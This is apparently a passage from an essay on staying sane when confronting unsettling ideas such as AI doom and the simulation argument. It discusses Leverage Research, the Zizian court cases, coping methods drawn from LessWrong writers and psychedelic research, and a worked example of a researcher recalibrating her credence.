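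Pace found the idea confusing. Salamon seemed to treat masking as a property of the puzzle, whereas he thought it depended on how a person approached the puzzle. He had also tutored maths, but unpaid and because his mother told him to, so he had little reason to chase results. He drew diagrams, asked the children what they understood and had fun, and he noticed no such effect. Salamon agreed that what counts as a puzzle varies from person to person. She said she wasn't very satisfied with her distinction and asked for help improving it.

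Salamon also raised a harder case, which applies directly to the simulation argument. A woman's reasoning about anthropics starts to produce very odd conclusions, and she feels uneasy about taking them seriously. If someone trains her to ignore the unease, she can follow the argument further, but she loses any information the feeling carried. The training helps one part of her mind see reality while hiding it from another part. Salamon doesn't say which part the woman should trust, and Salamon's definition can't settle it. The answer depends on whether the feeling or the reasoning has been more reliable on similar questions. Alexander appealed to the same kind of track record when he defended refusing to accept arguments in fields where he had often been fooled.

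So "reality-masking" doesn't sort puzzles neatly into two kinds, and Pace's complaint is fair. The tutoring example still suggests checking, in any group, whether the people giving feedback would find it easy to give bad news.

### What happened inside Leverage Research

Leverage's central theory, Connection Theory, was supposed to explain how a person's goals, beliefs and other mental processes fit together. Leverage's researchers drew charts of one another's minds. They also practised "belief reporting", in which a person firmly intended to tell the truth and then said what she "really" believed. In Brennan's example, someone reports that she doesn't love her partner and leaves him, although she was only briefly annoyed.

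This looks like a reality-masking puzzle. A trainer who expects to uncover a hidden belief will welcome one, so the participant learns to produce them. If she then leaves her partner, the break-up seems to confirm the belief she reported, and nothing in the procedure would show if she had been wrong.

The researchers noticed that their theory was incomplete, so they turned to bodywork and other unconventional practices. They came to believe that mental processes could pass between people through signals such as tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Over time, through a series of fairly small steps, many researchers became convinced that the occult was a real way of influencing the subconscious. Eventually, even deciding who should buy the groceries meant allowing for colleagues' beliefs about magic.

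Research groups usually hid their work from other groups in the same organisation, so the saner groups had no chance to correct the others, and some groups began to suspect sabotage. Former members told Brennan that no single person was to blame. One trainer might break someone down in a six-hour session, then lie awake with panic attacks that her own sessions had caused.

Some of Leverage's groups stayed basically normal to the end, especially those with practical goals, such as one developing a cryptocurrency. Brennan finds the same pattern elsewhere. People from groups that went wrong remembered constantly talking about psychology and one another, including tense ten-hour conversations about what someone had meant by eating the last crisp, while those from groups that didn't, such as Benton House, remembered scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok, learning to drive and getting a first programming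 job.

Salamon's organisation, CFAR, is an awkward case for this pattern because its subject is psychology. Brennan says that CFAR sometimes blurred the line between developing its courses, managing staff and giving therapy, but never became like Leverage. It mostly tried new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour at a time, and kept those that seemed to leave people happier and better off. This was a sensible precaution, but the volunteers may only have seemed better off, just as Salamon's students only seemed to understand their maths. The risk is smaller with volunteers who go home afterwards, because they have less reason to please the teacher than colleagues who live with her.

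Comparing Leverage's own groups gives better evidence than comparing Leverage with Benton House, because Leverage's groups shared an employer and a culture. The comparison still doesn't show that long talks about feelings *caused* the trouble. Unhappy groups have more to talk about, and the people who chose psychological work may have been more troubled to begin with. Causation probably ran both ways, because discussing a small quarrel for hours rarely helps.

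### The Zizians and the courts

The Zizians take their name from Jack LaSota, known as Ziz, whom officials describe as their leader. Reporters usually describe the members as young computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. The group has been linked to six deaths in California, Pennsylvania and Vermont. The cases are at different stages, and "linked" doesn't mean that a court has found the group guilty of six murders.

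In Vermont, Teresa Youngblut is accused of killing David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, after a traffic stop on 20 January 2025, and could face the death penalty if convicted. Keays (2026) reports in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* that a hearing in September 2026 was the first in more than a year. The judge was worried about how slowly the two sides were sharing evidence and set another hearing for 23 November.

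According to court records, Youngblut got out of the car and fired at the agents without warning, and agents shot dead Youngblut's companion, Felix Bauckholt, as he tried to draw a gun. According to NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026), officials said they had stopped the car over Bauckholt's visa, which a database wrongly listed as expired. But Youngblut's lawyer says the agents already knew the visa was valid and had decided to remove the pair from the car by force on suspicion of "alien smuggling". The lawyer made this claim in a motion, and no court has ruled on it in the reported proceedings.

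Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko in June 2026 with murdering her parents, Richard and Rita, who were shot at home on New Year's Eve 2022. WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* quotes the district attorney as saying, "We don't have a smoking gun." He said the case rests on many smaller pieces of evidence, including shell casings that match some found behind Zajko's house in Vermont and a recording in which someone outside her parents' door says "Mom". He also said that she later wrote a list of mistakes made in the killings. Law & Crime's *Mom trying to 'bury the hatchet' with daughter gunned down* adds that investigators don't know who fired. Zajko had written in a 2025 open letter, "I didn't murder my parents."

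LaSota has not been charged with any of the killings, according to *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* (Moise, 2026), a Romanian summary of American reporting. She has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of illegally possessing guns and ammunition, which carries up to 15 years in prison. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported on 12 November that she would represent herself.

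### Whether the beliefs did the damage

Many academics who study abusive groups think the harm comes mainly from sleep loss, threats, isolation and a manipulative leader, and that the group's beliefs are an excuse. Most of Brennan's interviewees disagreed. They said that isolation made things worse but that the beliefs were the core of the problem.

Brennan applies this to the Zizians, and has no doubt that a belief about decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, led to violence. They believed that a person should always escalate when threatened, and had argued for this seriously and coherently for years. Some reasoning of this kind is reasonable, since someone known never to give in to threats may receive fewer of them. But a rule of always escalating ignores the possibility that the person has misread the situation, or that their opponent will escalate too.

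Brennan's best evidence that nobody had to be coerced is Maximilian Snyder. Brennan describes him as the alleged murderer of Curtis Lind, the main witness in a case against several Zizians. Before his arrest, Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If the accusation is true, the blog may have influenced him without the usual group pressures. But an explanation also has to account for the blog's other readers, nearly all of whom presumably hurt nobody.

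There are other reasons for caution. Brennan admits that any account of the Zizians' inner life is speculative, because the group has no former members to interview. The Vermont shooting isn't evidence that decision theory leads to violence until a court has established what happened. The Zizians also believed that half of the brain could sleep while the other half stayed awake, and Brennan thinks their attempts to do this probably damaged their reasoning. So even in Brennan's account, the dangerous belief came with isolation and possibly poor sleep. People who attribute their past actions to ideas may also be giving the more flattering explanation, since following an argument is less embarrassing than being afraid of losing a bedroom.

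The harm probably required both the beliefs and the conditions. A rule about always escalating is fairly harmless in a seminar where other people object to it and everyone goes home afterwards. Exhausted friends who live together without such a doctrine may have nothing worse than a terrible quarrel.

### A few cases and no base rate

One of Brennan's interviewees suggested that rationalists may be no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Abuse, bad workplaces and even murder happen everywhere, and they attract more attention when the people involved have an unusual philosophy.

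This objection is serious because Brennan describes half a dozen groups but gives no rate. Suppose 10,000 people have spent time in the rationalist community, and six groups of 20 went badly wrong. That would be 120 people, or 1.2%. This rate would be alarming if the rate among similar young people elsewhere were 0.1%, but unremarkable if it were 2%. These numbers are invented, and the article doesn't provide real ones.

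Publicity distorts the comparison further. If journalists hear about every group that falls out over demons but only one in 50 of those that fall out over rent, a community with odd beliefs will look 50 times as dangerous as an ordinary one with the same amount of trouble. The communities being compared also need to have similar members. If rationalist groups attract more than their share of people who are ill, poor or estranged from their families, a higher rate of breakdown might reflect who joined rather than what the group did to them.

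The individual accounts may still be true, and a woman can decide whether to move into a particular house without knowing the rate for the whole community. She can find out who owns the house, whether her job depends on its owners, and what happened to the last person who left.

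## Methods for keeping judgement sound

Even people with sensible friends sometimes have to handle frightening thoughts alone at night. People who have worried about AI for years have suggested ways to do this, mostly because these ways worked for them. That is weak evidence, since most people probably stay sane through frightening news without any method. If 95 in 100 people would stay sane anyway, and a good method raises this to 99, then one user staying sane is only 1.04 times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't. It therefore matters more whether there is a plausible reason for a method to work, and whether its user can tell when it is failing.

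### Deciding to stay sane

In his December 2025 essay *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky explains how he lives with the belief that the world is on course to end.

His oldest method is to avoid becoming a cliché. He writes fiction, and he thinks a character who goes mad as doom approaches is too predictable to write or to imitate. He says he began at about nine, when he decided not to become the obvious, dramatic version of a clever child. This could work for people who are partly copying how they think someone in their position should behave. It does less for someone whose insomnia has nothing to do with playing a role, and it guards only against the kinds of madness that appear in stories. A commenter under the essay points out that some failures are undramatic, such as using contempt to dismiss unwelcome information.

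Yudkowsky's second method is to remember that the catastrophe isn't about him. He describes someone who, years before modern AI, believed they were about to build a general AI. After meeting Yudkowsky, this person began to agonise over having almost destroyed the world. They had been nowhere near doing so, but Yudkowsky thinks the agonising would have been a mistake even if they had come close, because it was another way of making the story about themselves. Yudkowsky had spent his teenage years trying to speed up the development of self-improving AI. He reviewed what he had done wrong and changed his policies, but didn't make a show of regret.

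It is useful to distinguish reviewing a mistake from dwelling on it, because a review can end once a person knows what to change. But someone who tries too hard not to dwell on mistakes may also ignore facts about herself that she needs to know, such as how little she has slept in the past few days.

The third method is to decide to stay sane, which depends on distinguishing a plan from a prediction. Yudkowsky can sometimes get out of bed by picturing himself getting up in a few seconds and letting the picture turn into movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan. Similarly, he refuses to keep a picture of himself doing something foolish as the end of the world approaches. He thinks people who keep telling themselves that a breakdown would be natural may be rehearsing one. He doesn't recommend believing something because the belief would be useful. Someone can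 think they have a 20% chance of panicking during a talk without planning to panic.

Yudkowsky expects almost nobody to be able to copy these methods, and tells readers who can't to find their own. He calls sanity "a skill issue", meaning that people can hope to learn it, not that they should feel bad if they haven't. He makes an exception for illness. If someone acts strangely because her brain produces too little of some chemical, he thinks medication is probably easier and more effective than clearer thinking.

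That exception matters because a person often can't tell for herself which kind of trouble she has. Someone in the early stages of psychosis might decide that she is sane and not see a doctor. The method seems safest for milder problems that a person has already noticed. Raymond Arnold, who asked Yudkowsky to write the essay, had caught himself becoming melodramatic about human extinction and found that he could choose not to be.

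Sotala replied that staying sane also requires knowing what to do. The end of the world is so unlike anything people have prepared for that they may not know what a sane response would be. Someone who found meaning in leaving a mark on a world that would last could avoid every dramatic gesture and still not know how to spend an ordinary day. A reply to Sotala offers a base plan, "Stay still, die quietly", which a person can replace whenever she thinks of a better one. This shows that there is always an alternative to flailing, but to improve on the base plan she has to judge whether another plan is better, and she may no longer be able to do that.

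### Treating alarm as a symptom

In the 2022 essay "Here's the Exit", the LessWrong writer Valentine argued that much of the alarm about AI comes from emotional pain that people can't bear to look at. On his account, a person's mind keeps distracting her from the pain, but she still feels traces of it and attributes them to something outside her, such as AI. Her body then stays ready to fight or flee a danger that isn't physically present. Valentine's remedy is to face the pain until she no longer needs the distraction, much as an alcoholic has to face whatever makes her want to drink.

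One reader said this would have been tremendously good advice for them in the past, although they still thought AI might kill everyone. Another knew two people in a similar spiral about the environment and thought they had an anxiety problem. Worrying about the planet gave them a respectable explanation for how they felt, so they never looked for help.

The main objection was that Valentine had assumed everyone shared his experience. Several people replied that they felt nothing of the kind and still expected AI to wipe out humanity. One critic would have found the essay very valuable if it had said that *some* people are like this and explained how to tell who is. Another complained that the same argument could be used to dismiss anything people care about, even a baseball team.

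Valentine's claim is also hard to test. He held that people caught in this pattern can't tell whether they are solving a problem or distracting themselves, so their denials are weak evidence against it. Even when he is right about someone, that is not evidence about AI.

A rough test is whether the fear changes with news about AI. If it eases after good news and grows after bad news, it is probably at least partly about AI. If it stays the same whatever happens, or moves to a different disaster, an older cause is more likely. One commenter spent their teens and twenties dreading nuclear war and environmental collapse, and eventually traced the dread to a fear of their own death.

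Valentine wrote that there is basically no point in people with this pattern working on AI risk until they have dealt with it. A commenter agreed that deep fear often leads to bad decisions, but replied that people who were still sorting out their emotions have probably done almost all the important work in history. He recommended making progress on a few concrete problems rather than trying to track everything that might affect AI risk.

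That seems better advice for most people. A concrete problem gives results that don't depend on the researcher's mood, and the groups that Brennan found had stayed normal were mostly busy with practical tasks. Looking inward can also go on forever, and one commenter said this had happened to them and several friends. Another reader, who already used many of Valentine's techniques, gave up on the essay because it left them feeling awful and helpless. But work can also hide distress. Valentine may have had in mind someone who does 12 hours of excellent research a day and dreads every holiday.

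### Leaving a line of retreat

Another method is to picture the world in which a frightening claim is true, and work out how one would live there, before judging whether the claim is true. Yudkowsky suggests this in *Leave a Line of Retreat*, first published on 25 February 2008. He took the name from Sun Tzu's advice to leave a surrounded enemy a way out.

One of his examples is a worker who may lose her job. She should first calculate how long her savings would last and look at who is hiring, and only then estimate the chance of being laid off. If she finds that she could live on her savings for eight months and that people in her field usually find work within four, she can read her employer's accounts with less need for them to be reassuring. The method works well for bucket errors because it separates "Is this true?" from "Could I bear it?" The child who refused to admit a spelling mistake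 first needed to learn that writers make them too.

The exercise of imagining a different world isn't supposed to change anyone's credence. A commenter on a later reposting of the essay objected that it isn't a good argument, and could work only briefly, on someone who never had reasons for her belief. This is correct but misses the exercise's purpose. A person can check whether the exercise has changed her credence by writing it down before and after. If imagining the claim has raised it from 10% to 25%, she should go back to 10%. Carlsmith's reaction to the paper about simulated AI agents was a similar mistake.

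The exercise can also fail completely. A writer who recommends a similar one describes a friend who was changing careers with no safety net and had panic attacks at the thought of failing. The friend tried to come to terms with the possibility but couldn't. The fear was reasonable and there was no good line of retreat, so a loan or a spare room would probably have helped more. The exercise is also a poor choice for someone with OCD, who may repeat it every night.

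This method suits the simulation argument well, because a person would do mostly the same things tomorrow if she were in a simulation. It suits extinction less well, because there would be no life afterwards to plan. The writer with the anxious friend has a version for such cases, in which a person pictures the worst in detail without telling herself that she would cope. The idea is that an outcome she can't bear to consider has unlimited weight in her decisions. Once she has pictured it, she can compare it with other things, though it may still outweigh them all.

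### Waiting before irreversible decisions

After a large change of belief, a person can put off any decision that she couldn't undo. The case for this is simple arithmetic. Say that p is the chance that waiting will change her mind, L is what she would lose by having acted too soon, and d is what the delay costs if she turns out to have been right. She should wait if

p × L > (1 − p) × d

Suppose a woman wants to resign because of something she came to believe at the weekend. She thinks there is a 40% chance that a month's reflection would change her mind, and that finding an equally good job would take a year. If the belief holds up, she loses a month of better work by waiting. Her expected loss is 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 months if she resigns now and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 months if she waits, so she should wait. If the chance of changing her mind were only 5%, she would expect to lose 0.6 months by resigning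 now and 0.95 months by waiting, so she should resign now.

A simpler version of the rule is to carry on as before until the shock has passed. LessWrong writers often defend this with a line by the science fiction writer Greg Egan, "It all adds up to normality". According to LessWrong's *Egan's Law*, a good explanation adds to people's understanding without changing what they already know to be true. Even if the world is a simulation, cups still stay on tables. But the line concerns what people have already observed, so it doesn't guarantee that life in 2035 will look like life today.

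Carrying on regardless can also be the more dangerous choice. A commenter discussing that rule proposed a better one, which is that someone who suspects her work does harm should compare the risks of stopping and continuing, without assuming that continuing is safe. She shouldn't resign at once, because that is hard to reverse, but she could take some holiday while she thinks. If she has been giving money to a cause she now doubts, she can stop today and start again next month.

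The best argument for carrying on is that people usually have several reasons for what they do, and notice the doubtful one first. An activist who loses faith in her campaign may forget that she is also training two new colleagues. Another commenter warned that most people may only be able to make a major change in their behaviour during a shock, so those who delay may never change. Setting a fixed date for the decision deals with this risk.

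People who took psychedelic drugs in clinical trials gave similar advice in *Participant experiences and recommendations for psychedelic clinical trials and future treatment delivery*. Several had felt an urge to analyse their experience immediately in case they forgot it. They recommended setting aside time for its meaning to emerge gradually and not settling on a fixed interpretation too early. Someone who has just read a gripping argument can write it down so she doesn't forget it, and wait before deciding whether she accepts it.

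The waiting period gives people time to think for themselves. *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, written when impressive new AI results had alarmed many people on LessWrong, advises readers to form their own models before they react to the alarm of people they respect. They may still conclude that alarm is the right response. Few readers can build a full model of AI progress in a month, but most can find out which claim the alarm depends on.

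How much of ordinary life to put on hold depends on how long the danger will last. An essay on the LessWrong Curated Podcast (2022) notes that some people have suspended parts of their lives because they regard AI as an emergency. It argues that missing a night's sleep to escape a burning house is sensible, but nobody can miss sleep for five years.

In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Mowshowitz (2023) recommends keeping a normal life and avoiding drastic, irreversible changes. He argues that this is better for people's minds, keeps their friendships and careers intact, and protects them if the future turns out to be fairly normal. The last reason weakens as a normal future becomes less likely, and comments on the essay's LessWrong version reflect this. One commenter says the core messages still seem true but need updating for 2025. Another had wanted to send the essay to someone newly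 frightened, but found that its opening, on how AI progress might stall, no longer seemed to apply.

A person can adapt to shorter AI timelines without risking everything on them being right. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, one contributor says their expected date for advanced AI moved about 20 years closer within a few months, which felt like receiving a terminal diagnosis. They sought counselling, and antidepressants helped. They still save for retirement, but they also spend more freely, hold more parties and are moving into AI work. Most of those changes would be easy to reverse.

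### What helped people after ontological shock

The most systematic evidence comes from people who took psychedelic drugs. "Ontological shock", a phrase from the theologian Paul Tillich, now often means the disorientation people feel after an experience overturns their picture of reality. Argyri's team drew on a survey of 608 people who had difficulties lasting more than a day after taking such drugs. *Extended difficulties following the use of psychedelic drugs* reports that about 15% of the responses described derealisation, and that some of these people felt they were in a film or a computer game.

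Argyri, Evans and colleagues (2025) chose the interviewees for *Navigating groundlessness* from the 102 survey respondents who had described an existential struggle. They interviewed 28 by video for 40 to 95 minutes each, and kept 26 of the interviews. Fifteen of the 26 interviewees reported derealisation or questioning reality, 12 had been obsessed with making sense of the experience, and seven had had psychotic or paranoid experiences.

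These are some of the things they said had helped or made matters worse:

| What participants described | Number out of 26 |
|---|---|
| **Helped:** "grounding" practices, such as yoga, swimming or time in nature | 22 |
| **Helped:** support from other people | 22 |
| **Helped:** reframing the experience or gaining distance from it | 17 |
| **Helped:** practical measures, including therapy, medication and a return to familiar habits | 16 |
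| **Helped:** learning about what had happened, or drawing on earlier experience | 15 |
| **Made it worse:** a lack of support or understanding | 18 |
| **Made it worse:** obsessive or escapist coping, including more drugs | 14 |

One interviewee, Max, had searched books and talks for a sentence about the nature of reality that would cure his anxiety, but this made it worse. A small routine helped more. When he noticed himself ruminating, he counted down from three, told himself that the thought was there but wasn't helping, and turned his attention to his body. Another interviewee, Theo, no longer knew who he was and relied on the routine of going to work. Reading can help, though. Beth had feared she would be "crazy forever" until she read that other people had come through similar crises, which answered her question and let her stop asking it.

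Meditation helped some people and hurt others. Ida found that turning inwards kept her caught up in her thoughts, whereas naming what she could see and hear brought her attention back to her surroundings. Hume's backgammon and dinner are similar to the practices that helped.

The interviews had no comparison group, so nobody can tell from them how much of the recovery was due to any practice. People who improve with time may credit whatever they were doing when it happened. All but two of the 26 interviewees had been going through some personal difficulty before they took the drug. Most of the researchers had taken psychedelics themselves, and eight had had similar lasting difficulties, which probably helped them understand the interviewees but may also have influenced what they noticed. *Practitioner perspectives on extended difficulties and optimal support strategies following psychedelic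 experiences* lends the findings some support. The therapists and other practitioners in that study also describe clients who ruminate over unanswerable questions, and they list grounding practices and help from other people among the kinds of support.

These lessons apply only partly to someone unsettled by an argument. A drug can produce an overwhelming conviction with no reasons behind it, so Max could fairly decide that what he saw was true of his own mind and not of the universe. The simulation argument has premises, and grounding activities such as swimming don't test them. Grounding can help a reader calm down and sleep, but she still has to assess the argument later. Several interviewees also felt better once they gave up their need for answers. Giving up the search is sensible when it is causing the suffering, but someone who decides how to spend research money can't give up on every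 hard question.

If the trials that Argyri and colleagues cite are typical, trials of treatment for existential distress have mostly studied a very different group. In two randomised trials from 2016, patients with life-threatening cancer had less depression and anxiety after treatment with psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. But 12 of the 26 interviewees had taken psilocybin, alone or with other drugs, before their troubles began, so existential distress can also follow its use in other settings. The trials offer some hope that even a fear of something real, such as one's own death, can respond to treatment. They don't show that any treatment works for fear of AI, and they are no reason for a frightened person to try psilocybin at home.

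### A researcher persuaded overnight

The following case and its figures are invented. A researcher who tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour reads about the simulation argument until three on Sunday morning. She wakes at eight, convinced that she is probably simulated and should resign. She has breakfast, goes for a walk with her sister, and sits down with a notebook.

Her first attempt to name the premise that changed her mind is "It all fits together", which isn't a premise. Her second attempt identifies one. She had always thought it quite likely that the world contains far more sims than non-sims, but had assumed she was a non-sim because she knew the details of her own life. The essay persuaded her that those details don't settle whether she is a sim.

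**Her credence before and after.** She writes down three possibilities, then works out the most that this premise could do for the idea that she is a sim:

| Possibility | Saturday | Sunday morning | The most her premise supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world has few or no sims | 55% | 40% | 55% |
| It is full of sims, but she isn't one | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| She is a sim | 5% | 60% | 45% |

The premise is about who she is, so it doesn't change her estimate of how many simulated people there are. At most, it shifts the whole 40% to the possibility that she is simulated, bringing that probability to 45%. She can't find a premise that supports the other 15 points, and attributes them to the time of day.

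She doesn't have to move the whole 40% either. If she drops it and scales up the rest instead, she ends at about 8%. Halfway between 8% and 45% is roughly 27%. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the premise is sound, and if it isn't she goes back to 5%:

0.6 × 0.27 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.18

So she writes down 18%. It is a rough figure, but unlike the 60% she can explain where it came from.

She spends ten minutes assuming that she is a sim and lists what she would do differently. Her sister still needs help moving house on Friday, the AI systems she tests could still hurt people in her world, and her rent is still due. The only large change on her list is resigning. She sees that this depends on a second claim, that her work would be worthless in a simulation, and that the essay gave no argument for it.

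She scores the job at 10 if the work matters and 0 if it doesn't, and a year of travel at 3 either way. With q for the chance that the work is worthless, the job is better as long as

10 × (1 − q) > 3

which means that q has to be below 70%. Even if she had been right to put 60% on being a sim, and certain that nothing done in a simulation matters, she should have stayed.

She will ask a colleague who thinks the argument is weak and a friend who takes it seriously whether it matters that no simulation would contain exactly her experiences. She will ask them separately, without telling them her own view. This question is much easier to answer than whether she is simulated. She also asks her sister to tell her if she stops sleeping, cancels plans or can't talk about anything but simulations. If her sister does, she will see a doctor before she reads another paper.

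She sets a date four weeks away for her decision and writes it in her diary. Until then she won't resign or touch her pension. She also won't announce her new belief online, since people find it hard to abandon a position they have defended in public. She limits her reading on the subject to an hour each Saturday afternoon.

Her colleague answers that no sim would see the books on her shelf, so she has evidence that she isn't one. Her friend replies with the case of the random specks of light. She finds the friend's answer good but is less sure that it applies to whole lives and histories, so she lowers the chance that her premise is sound from 60% to 40%. On the date in her diary she repeats the calculation and gets about 14%, nearly three times her credence on the Saturday she began reading. She keeps the job, and would have kept it even if the friend had convinced her completely and she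 had gone up to 45%.

Suppose instead that by the second Wednesday she had filled 60 pages of the notebook, mostly between midnight and five, and had forgotten about the move on Friday. Her sister should then take her to a doctor, and the date in the diary should be postponed until she has been sleeping normally for a few weeks.
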